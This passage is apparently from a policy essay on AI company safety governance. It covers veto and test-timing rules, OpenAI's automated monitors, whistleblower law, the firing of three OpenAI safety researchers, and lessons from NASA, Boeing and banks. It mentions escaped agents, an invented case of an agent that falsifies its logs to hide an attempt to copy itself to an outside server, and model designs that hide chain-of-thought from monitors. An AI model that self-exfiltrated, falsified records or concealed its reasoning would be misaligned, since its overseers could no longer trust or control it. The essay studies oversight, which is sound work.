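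Someone with a veto may be too cautious and keep useful products from people, or may rarely use it for fear of being fired. Executives can also appoint someone unlikely to object. A company could reduce these problems by letting the head of safety block a launch for 30 days, unless the board's safety committee overturns the block in writing. The chief executive could still appeal quickly, but the committee would make the decision.

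Control of the test schedule matters almost as much. A safety team with real authority gets a minimum period to test the final version of the model, and the period restarts if engineers change the model substantially. The marketing department learns the launch date after the tests end. An outsider with access to the company's calendar could easily check this by comparing the day managers set the launch date with the day testers delivered their report. If managers always set the date first and never move it, the test results probably don't affect the decision to launch.

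It also matters who bears the burden of proof. For some high-risk training and testing, OpenAI now puts it on those who want to continue. Automated monitors page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, NASA's managers left the engineers to prove that the cold was dangerous.

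That rule is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can stop something themselves, although it covers internal work, not launches. A similar rule for launches would cancel a release automatically unless the reviewers had signed by a set date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, suggests something similar for training. It argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning continues. How much this would restrain the company depends on who can reject the documents.

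When an executive overrules the safety team, somebody should write down the objection, the reasons for rejecting it and the executive's name, and send a copy to the board. This takes almost no effort. It makes the executive think about how the decision will look if the model later hurts someone, and it lets the board see whether executives keep rejecting the same kind of warning. OpenAI promises to record its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, but its framework contains no promise to record the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the group's advice.

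Members of OpenAI's advisory group need approval from the chief executive, or his designee, to serve another year, so a member who blocks profitable launches may reasonably worry about not being reappointed. Longer fixed terms, with removal only by the board, would make members freer to object.

Companies could publish much of this without revealing technical secrets. An annual report might state that the safety team reviewed 31 launches, asked for changes to 14, delayed 6 and objected to 3, and that executives overruled one of those objections. A year without objections would be harder to interpret. The team might have settled every problem with the engineers months before launch, or it might have stopped objecting because it always lost. Embedded evaluators could tell which had happened by reading early drafts of the test reports and asking the testers what they had left out of the final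 ones.

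## What happens to employees who object?

An employee who loses an argument about safety can accept the decision, resign, or take the objection to someone else. The last choice often helps outsiders most, because staff see test results and near misses long before anyone else does. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company answered subpoenas about escaped agents with little more than public material and redacted messages. If so, an engineer with access to the incident logs could tell the state more than it has learned through its subpoenas.

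That engineer would personally gain little from speaking up. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of preventing an accident that would cost other people $50 million, and a 20% chance of getting the engineer fired and forfeiting $1 million in unvested shares. On average, the warning is worth $5 million to others and costs the engineer $200,000 in shares. Anyone who considers only their own interests will keep quiet, and so will many people who care about others but need their salary to pay a mortgage.

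### Where an employee can take a concern

Most employees who object start with a manager, who can often fix the problem the same day. The usual risk is that nothing happens. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from twenty House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

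An internal hotline lets people report without giving their names. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of California's frontier AI law, notes that companies can probably work out who sent a report, and that the law doesn't explicitly bar them from trying. If only six people saw a test result, leaving out a name does little to hide who reported it.

Employees can take objections to the company's board, which outranks the chief executive, but may find it hard to do so confidentially. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators who examined Altman's conduct after the board tried to remove him in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says OpenAI fired him on a pretext in April 2024, after he took security concerns to the board. OpenAI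 accused him of leaking. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Regulators have legal powers, and the law protects many reports to them. But LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company is dangerous but hasn't broken a law. An employee who reports such a company could risk their career and see no action taken.

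Going public can get results where private complaints fail. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, describe how Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. But employees who go public have the least legal protection, and publishing a secret may help a competitor or a criminal.

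Some employees turn to researchers at outside safety organisations, who understand the technical evidence better than most journalists or officials. The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI mainly concerned such conversations.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI's exit papers used to include a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and departing employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. The papers also barred signers from revealing that the promise existed, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up equity to be free to criticise OpenAI.

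Vox published the terms that May. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the equity clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company dropped the terms and began releasing former employees from them.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had accused OpenAI of using illegally restrictive severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In a letter to the company, U.S. senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI had them too.

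By then, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted their argument that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" can't change this. The employees also thought ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow, because they mostly cover illegal acts and many of the dangers of AI don't involve breaking the law.

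The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that the signatories wanted staff to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to tolerate open debate, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public if those routes failed.

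This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. A mistaken employee could needlessly reveal a valuable secret. But if a company never allows public disclosure, its staff have no recourse if the board and the regulator both ignore a real danger.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

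Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on chain of thought, the written notes in which a model works through a problem. People can read these notes for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason longer while writing less down. Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide the notes from people, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

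On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI searched for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, managers called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

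| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | Korbak and Balesni blame their safety work |
| Did they leak secrets? | They "mishandled sensitive information" | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside |
| Did it matter that they used Signal? | The company hadn't approved it, but it wasn't the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice |
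| What did Wang do wrong? | Her access to an executive's email was not itself the problem | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |
| Did OpenAI explain its reasons? | It generally keeps individual employment matters private | It gave them nothing in writing |

Nobody disputes that OpenAI inspected the phones or that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Both sides agree that the three researchers had openly raised safety concerns. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that they had "championed their voices" in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

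In the same statement, OpenAI claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond anything the three had described. It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding them. It also had reason to worry about spying, since authorities had recently arrested a man accused of bugging its meetings. But outsiders can't check the accusation without details, and thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't claim to have told the three what the further breach was.

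In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He also had a professional reason to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the agents' logs. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its "near-term interests" as a corporation.

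The researchers firmly deny leaking to The Information, but they are less firm in denying that they broke OpenAI's rules. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They say Korbak "made every effort" to comply with the policies of the time, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak could have made every effort and still broken a rule, and Balesni's managers may have considered more details sensitive than he did. Both sides could therefore be telling the truth as they see it.

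OpenAI could also have had mixed motives. A manager tired of an employee's campaigning may punish a breach for which a quieter colleague would have received only a warning.

Better evidence would include the written rules in force that August and any record of the permission Balesni says he had to speak to Greenblatt. The Signal messages would also help, but some have disappeared, so the best evidence for either side may no longer exist. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed the executive's email, but she says she did so once, by accident. The company's access logs should show which account is right.

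The most revealing evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff. Its account would look weak if, say, it had found 20 employees using unapproved apps to talk to outsiders but dismissed only three prominent safety campaigners, and much stronger if it had also dismissed a salesperson for the same thing. The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

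### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Wang wrote that anyone who does either "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI replied that it has never dismissed an employee for raising concerns and that staff debate safety every day.

The fear Korbak describes is plausible, because staff can't avoid a mistake if their employer won't say what it was. But he and Wang have a dispute with OpenAI, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm the claim in public. An outside organisation could test it with an anonymous annual survey at several developers. The survey would ask staff whether they know how to report a safety concern, whether they would use that route, and what happened to the last person they know who did. If 90% know about the hotline but only 20% would use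 it, the company has a trust problem that publicising the hotline more won't solve.

Clear rules would help as well. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors set a rule for one group, Apollo Research. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. The rule is clear, but it prevents these employees from raising a concern with the assessors in private.

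### What the law protects

California's general whistleblower statute already protected employees of frontier developers who report violations of the law, including the state's SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

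The danger must be "specific and substantial", and it must come from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

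The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people, but only when they report breaches of EU law. The AI Act extends the directive to cover reports of violations of the Act.

| | California: any employee | California: covered employee | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else has protection? | No contractors | No contractors | Contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives at risk of retaliation at work |
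| What can they report? | Violations of law | Also catastrophic risks that break no law | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Whom can they tell? | Government, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | For catastrophic risks: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in some cases |

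The Californian law protects employees most through its rules of proof. An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees who were dismissed for several reasons, because they don't have to show that the report was the only one. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from using their rights.

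SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

LawAI puts the official penalty at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Damages in a lawsuit could be a bigger deterrent. The definition of a covered employee is unclear and might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow and criticizes the law for setting no proper time limit for claims. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, whom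 developers often hire to test models for dangers, but the California Legislature removed that protection.

Under the EU directive, an employee can go public if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is reason to believe the public faces imminent danger. An employer that then dismisses the employee has to show that it had other grounds. National laws set the penalties, so remedies vary between countries. These rules probably protect an engineer in Dublin but not a colleague in San Francisco.

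US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers to federal officials, members of Congress or their own managers, even where no law has been broken. Congress does not appear to have passed it. That matters because, as LawAI notes, "federal authority" in SB 53 may not include members of Congress, so an OpenAI employee who sent Casar evidence of a catastrophic risk that broke no law might have no protection under SB 53.

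### Two invented disclosures

Imagine an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco who investigates misbehaving AI agents. She finds that an agent that employees use every day falsified its logs to hide an attempt to copy itself to an outside server. She thinks this is a critical safety incident, which the company must report to the state within 15 days. Her manager calls it a glitch, and the company doesn't report it by the deadline.

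In the first version of the story, she sends the logs to California's attorney general. The law protects her both as a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk and as an ordinary employee reporting a violation. If the company fires her two months later, an email from her manager complaining about the report would help her show that the report contributed to her firing. The company would then need strong proof that it had another reason to fire her. A bad performance review would help the company if it was written before the incident, but not if it was written a week after her report.

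Small changes to the facts would weaken her position. If she were a contractor, neither California statute would protect her unless she persuaded a court that she was really an employee. If the likely harm were 40 deaths and the company had broken no law, SB 53 wouldn't cover her report. The law would protect an accountant at the same company who reported the missed deadline, but not one who reported a catastrophic danger when the company had broken no law.

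In the second version, she sends the same logs over Signal to a friend at a safety non-profit who has studied this behaviour for years. He may understand them better than anyone in the attorney general's office, but he isn't on the statute's list of recipients. The company can therefore fire her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, even if she is right about the danger. The same applies if he is evaluating the model under contract to her employer, because he is neither her manager nor another employee.

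If she also reports to the attorney general the next day, that report is protected. But the company can cite the Signal message as an independent reason to dismiss her, and a court may well agree. The EU's exception for public disclosures wouldn't clearly help either, since she told one researcher rather than the public. She would be much safer sending the logs to the attorney general and suggesting that his staff consult her friend.

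The OpenAI researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt resemble the second disclosure, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect them, whatever the three shared. The law is more likely to protect the researchers' warnings inside the company. A court might accept that losing the ability to monitor a model is a specific and substantial danger, though it might also find the worry too general. If the court accepted it and the researchers could show that their warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its claim of a "significant breach of trust" in court.

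## Do larger or stronger safety teams prevent accidents?

To find out whether large safety teams, or teams with a veto, prevent harm, researchers would have to compare accident rates at AI companies with strong and weak teams. Outsiders can't do this because developers publish neither comparable counts of safety staff nor complete lists of accidents. OpenAI's disputed and delayed launches show how warnings affected particular decisions, but not what would have happened if the company had decided differently.

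There are also very few frontier developers. Suppose three companies with strong safety teams each have a 5% chance of a serious accident per year, and three with weak teams each have a 10% chance. Over five years, the first group would have 0.75 accidents on average and the second 1.5. But there is about a 44% chance that the companies with weak teams would have no more accidents than the others. Even with complete records, researchers could easily miss that strong teams halved the risk.

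Older industries have longer records and, in the case of banks, many more companies to compare.

### NASA's safety office

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reported in 1986. Its members were surprised to realise, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Safety staff were not on the telephone call the night before the launch, and they had no representative on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown.

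NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%, together about a third of one full-time job.

Elsewhere in NASA, Johnson Space Center in Houston had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in the hardware that Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supplied, including the boosters. Kennedy Space Center in Florida had many safety groups, but most reported to the managers responsible for preparing shuttles for launch. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development, and he had also lost staff.

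The commission blamed both the shortage of people and their lack of independence, but some of the failures it described had other causes. On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one problem with the O-rings in the boosters' field joints, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half had such problems, but nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, the head of reliability and quality at Marshall, said that if his staff had assembled the figures properly, the pattern "just jumps off the page at you". One person could have done this in an afternoon, so Marshall needed to make someone responsible for checking for trends more than it needed a large department.

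Safety staff had also cut off some of the information their colleagues received. In 1983 NASA greatly reduced the problems that its centres had to report to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and removed flight safety problems and trends from the list. The director of safety at Johnson Space Center in Houston had proposed the change, which he later said was meant to streamline the system. A larger safety staff or a better reporting line wouldn't necessarily have stopped him.

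The commission recommended a safety office with enough staff, direct authority over safety work throughout NASA, and a head who reported to the agency's administrator. NASA created the office and recruited George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it.

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not carried out the reform as the Rogers Commission intended. The head of the new office lacked direct authority over safety work, and the NASA programmes and centres whose decisions the safety staff checked still controlled the staff's budget. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

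NASA flew 87 successful shuttle missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, compared with 24 before Challenger, so the partial reform of its safety office may have helped. But NASA also redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and the flight record doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Boeing's thousand delegates

Boeing had far more safety staff than NASA's headquarters, and some of them had legal authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets manufacturers' employees do part of its work. At Boeing, more than 1,000 people approved designs, witnessed tests and inspected aircraft for the FAA. Boeing pays them, but the law requires them to act independently of the company when doing this work.

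After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered a review of how the company managed safety. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, completed in February 2024, is based on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by Boeing and two trade unions, and more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, each at least an hour long. Some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

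The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Senior managers had produced policies, training and a reporting portal called Speak Up, but many employees didn't know what the safety programme was for. Employees also doubted that Speak Up kept them anonymous and preferred to tell their own managers about problems. A manager who decided someone's pay could end up investigating that person's report. Boeing measured how many people completed safety training, but not what they had learned. Product safety made up only about 4% of the annual bonus awarded to executives for 2022.

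The panel judged that Boeing had enough people doing the regulator's work. It was more worried about experience, because many senior engineers had left or retired during the pandemic. Those who remained had more approvals to handle and less time to train newcomers. A headcount would not have shown this problem, because it counts new and senior engineers the same.

In 2021, Boeing had made these employees more independent by moving their administration away from the design engineers. The panel thought this had reduced interference, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings, and some engineers still answered to their old supervisors despite the new organisation chart. Staff at the regulator also said their own managers had sometimes reached agreements with Boeing that overruled the responsible specialists without consulting them.

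The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). This makes the findings more credible, but the panel did not test whether companies with similar problems have more accidents. It studied one manufacturer and had no mandate to investigate particular crashes.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

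Researchers can compare many banks, including those that avoided disaster. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, Journal of Finance, 2013) examined whether American banks with more powerful risk managers had smaller extreme losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli used company filings to score the risk management of 72 listed bank holding companies in every year from 1994 to 2009. Bank holding companies own banks and often other financial businesses. All 72 were among the 100 largest at the end of 2007, and together they held 78% of the assets in the US banking system.

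| Part of the score | What they recorded |
|---|---|
| Risk officer | Whether one official is responsible for risk across the whole company |
| Rank | Whether the risk officer is an executive |
| Place in the pay list | Whether the officer is one of the five best-paid executives |
| Relative pay | The officer's pay, without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay |
| Directors' experience | Whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance |
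| Committee activity | Whether that committee meets more often than the average one |

Principal component analysis combines the six items into the weighted sum that best captures how they vary together, so the weights don't depend on anyone's judgment of which items matter most. None of the items counts staff, so a risk officer with 5 assistants could score as highly as one with 500.

Banks differed much more in the rank of their risk officer than in whether they had one. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a risk officer, and by 2008 they all did. But over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. Ellul and Yerramilli noted that some banks may have appointed risk officers merely to satisfy bank supervisors, while traders and other executives kept real power.

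They measured extreme loss, or tail risk, as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year, about 13 days. The average across the sample was 4.7%.

When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, its tail risk in the next year was lower by 5.4% of the sample average in the basic analysis, and by 13.2% in the analysis that compared each bank with itself over time. The average loss on a very bad day would therefore fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%. That is a modest improvement, though even a small reduction in losses can matter to a bank that has borrowed heavily.

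The results for the financial crisis were similar. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had about 10.6% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. The researchers urged great caution about the exact sizes of these crisis effects.

### Did the risk officers cause the difference?

A cautious bank might hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case the officer would get credit for the bank's existing culture. A bank that takes large risks, on the other hand, has more reason to appoint a strong officer, which could make the officer look ineffective.

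Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways around this problem. They used each bank's score from the year before the losses. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removed the effect of anything constant, such as a lasting culture of caution. In another test, they accounted for the bank's losses in the previous two years, in case those had affected both its later risks and its choice of officer.

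They also looked for changes in risk management that a bank hadn't simply chosen for itself. Many banks strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in US banking law. The researchers used the average improvement at other banks of similar size to predict how strong each bank's own risk management would be later. Banks with stronger predicted risk management had lower tail risk.

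This works only if the other banks' improvements affected a bank's losses solely through its risk management. That is debatable, since supervisors may have put the same pressure on similar-sized banks to take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk managers restrain their colleagues and that banks sometimes become more cautious in several ways at once. They claim only that changes in caution can't explain the whole result.

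It is also unclear from the study which part of the score matters most. During the crisis, banks with better board oversight had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans, while banks where the officer's relative pay was higher had higher profits. Over the longer period, neither measure alone predicted tail risk in comparisons of each bank with itself over time.

Choosing the sample by size at the end of 2007 also left out banks that had failed or sold themselves before then. Even so, the study is better evidence than the NASA and Boeing inquiries, because it covers many companies and its scores come from documents the banks filed before the losses.

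### Why inquiries usually find a bad culture

Investigators who start from an accident will tend to find a weak safety culture even if it made no difference. Imagine that 700 of 1,000 organisations running dangerous equipment have weak safety offices. Suppose that the strength of the office has no effect on accidents, and 1% of the organisations have one. Inquiries into those ten accidents would find about seven weak offices. Anyone who read only the inquiries might conclude that weak offices cause accidents, although weak offices are just as common among the 990 organisations that nobody investigated.

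Investigators also know the outcome. The rise in O-ring damage looks obvious to anyone who knows that an O-ring failure destroyed Challenger, but engineers in 1985 were dealing with many other possible faults. The Boeing panel wasn't investigating an accident, but serious quality problems became public during its review, and the panel wrote that these amplified its concerns.

Kroll and colleagues are probably right that people usually knew of the hazard before a disaster, but people on successful projects know about hazards too. To find out whether ignored warnings are more common before disasters, researchers would also need to count them at organisations where nothing went wrong.

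Hindsight can make an ordinary arrangement look reckless, and it makes investigators more confident that a different arrangement would have prevented the accident. It doesn't affect findings about who reported to whom at Marshall or who was on the telephone the night before the launch.

Evidence also comes from successful programmes such as the US Navy's SUBSAFE, which checks work that affects whether a submarine's hull stays watertight. According to Kroll and colleagues, the only submarine covered by the programme and lost in an accident was USS Scorpion, after the Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner. This suggests that strict checking helps, although the Navy's submarines and crews also changed over the decades.

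### Do surveys of safety culture predict accidents?

Surveys could avoid some of the problems with inquiries, but only if researchers question staff before any accident happens. People who have just seen a colleague injured are likely to rate their employer's safety culture lower, even if it hasn't changed.

Psychological safety means being able to raise concerns or admit mistakes without fear of punishment. Kroll and colleagues note that studies of psychological safety and diversity at work have measured productivity and profit more often than safety. But they say certain kinds of team training can substantially improve safety when the training helps people overcome barriers such as rank.

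Accident counts can also mislead because a good safety culture encourages people to report accidents. Suppose one company has 50 incidents in a year and its staff report 40, while another has 100 and its staff report only 20. The second looks twice as safe although it has twice as many incidents. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by counting events that are hard to hide, such as deaths or bank losses that show up in share prices. An AI agent's brief escape from a test environment is much easier to leave unreported.

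### Numbers, independence and authority

| Organisation | Numbers | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA before Challenger | Very few at headquarters, many at some centres | Many reported to the managers whose work they checked | None took part in the main launch decisions |
| Boeing in 2023 | More than 1,000 delegates, which the panel considered enough | Better than before, but managers could still affect their pay | They could approve or reject work for the regulator, whose managers sometimes overruled specialists |
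| The 72 banks | Not measured | Measured partly, through the board's risk committee | Measured indirectly, through the risk officer's rank and pay |

None of these cases isolates the effect of team size. NASA was short of staff in some places, but its safety offices also lacked independence and influence. Boeing had enough people and still had serious problems. The bank study supports giving risk managers high standing but has no evidence on how many there should be.

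The effects of a safety team's size, independence and authority probably depend on each other, because a team prevents an accident only if it notices the danger, reports it and gets somebody to act. If a company's safety staff find half of all serious dangers, report half of those they find, and persuade managers to act on 40% of their reports, they prevent 10% of the accidents (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4).

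| Change | Share of accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| No change | 10% |
| More staff, who find 75% of dangers | 15% |
| More independence, so that staff report 90% of what they find | 18% |
| More authority, so that managers act on 90% of reports | 22.5% |
| All three changes | 61% |

In this example, each improvement makes the others more valuable. A study that measured only the number of safety staff could find almost no effect, even if adding staff helped a great deal at companies that listened to them.

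A company can find a danger and fail to act on it, as Silicon Valley Bank did. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank would be vulnerable if interest rates rose, then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rising rates led the bank to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. More analysts might have confirmed the danger, but the bank already had a correct warning.

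Larger teams can create new risks. Kroll and colleagues recommend some overlap between jobs so that people can check each other's work, but warn that overlap makes coordination harder. If five groups review a model, each may assume that another has checked the model's most dangerous ability.

### Can a company install a safety culture?

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as "an operating system to be installed", a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Executives who read about NASA and Boeing might do this by adding a safety department, a reporting portal and a compulsory course. Kroll and colleagues think culture affects whether people consider it legitimate to stop work, but doesn't itself stop the work. A junior engineer may feel free to object and still lose the argument if the company hasn't decided in advance to accept a delay.

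The psychologist James Reason was more optimistic. The FAA's panel quotes his view that a company can "socially engineer" a safety culture by putting the right parts together. But Reason also wrote that the culture develops gradually, as people keep using practical measures, and that a new commitment to safety after a disaster often doesn't last. He disagrees with Kroll and colleagues less than their metaphors suggest, because they would all expect little from a department that managers set up in a hurry and then ignored.

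Boeing had adopted Reason's five-part model of safety culture, but the various terms confused its employees. It also promoted three habits called "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw attention to speaking and little or none to seeking information or listening to it. The panel included safety specialists from NASA, yet as far as its members could tell, Boeing asked them almost nothing about what had worked elsewhere.

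A company can appoint an official critic and then ignore them. Kroll and colleagues describe experiments in which assigning one group member to argue against the others had little effect when that member didn't really disagree or when the group saw the objections as a formality. They conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

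Structures can still be useful despite these arguments. Reporting lines, budgets and written powers are among the few things managers can change quickly, and people may come to trust them if they see them work. If a tester delays a launch under a new rule and still gets promoted, colleagues get better evidence of the company's priorities than a training course would give them.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

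Frontier developers differ from these industries in ways that weaken the comparison. Aircraft engineers know many of the ways a wing or engine can fail because they have studied earlier failures. Even NASA, which was flying a new kind of vehicle, had a list of the parts whose failure could kill the crew. Nobody can write a similar list for a large language model, since its dangerous behaviour doesn't come from separate parts that engineers designed for known purposes.

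Airlines and nuclear operators have long records of accidents and near misses, and they need licences that regulators can refuse. Boeing's delegates apply the regulator's rules, but AI safety staff often have to invent the standard as well as judge whether a model meets it, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-6 Astra.

Aircraft designs also change much more slowly than AI systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate assessment of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it and people use it differently. If a safety team takes a month to complete a careful assessment, the company may have already replaced the product by the time the team finishes.

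The software industry is a closer comparison. Large technology companies employ site reliability engineers to keep their services running. Some agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and delay new features when a service exceeds the limit. Kroll and colleagues report that executives can often override the limit, but doing so takes time and effort because they have to account for the decision afterwards. This gives engineers real influence over launches at companies that like to move quickly.

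Reliability engineering works partly because a company can measure downtime every minute and lose customers over it within hours, so engineers quickly learn whether their limits are too strict or too loose. But a team trying to prevent an AI model from helping with a biological attack may see no attack for ten years, either because its safeguards are excellent or because nobody has tried to get past them.

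The lack of data could be a reason to trust safety teams less, since nobody can show that their judgements are accurate. It is also a reason to care more about their independence. If an engineer tests a bolt against an agreed standard, someone else can repeat the test and catch a biased result. There is no agreed standard for how often a model may try to escape a test environment before a company must stop, so that judgement depends much more on who makes it and what they stand to gain.

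Ellul and Yerramilli make a similar argument about banks. Traders can earn large bonuses for years by taking risks that rarely go wrong, and outsiders struggle to distinguish their profits from those of skilful colleagues. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore think a bank may need its own strong, independent risk managers. It can be just as hard to tell whether a run of successful AI launches reflects good safety work or risks that haven't yet gone wrong.

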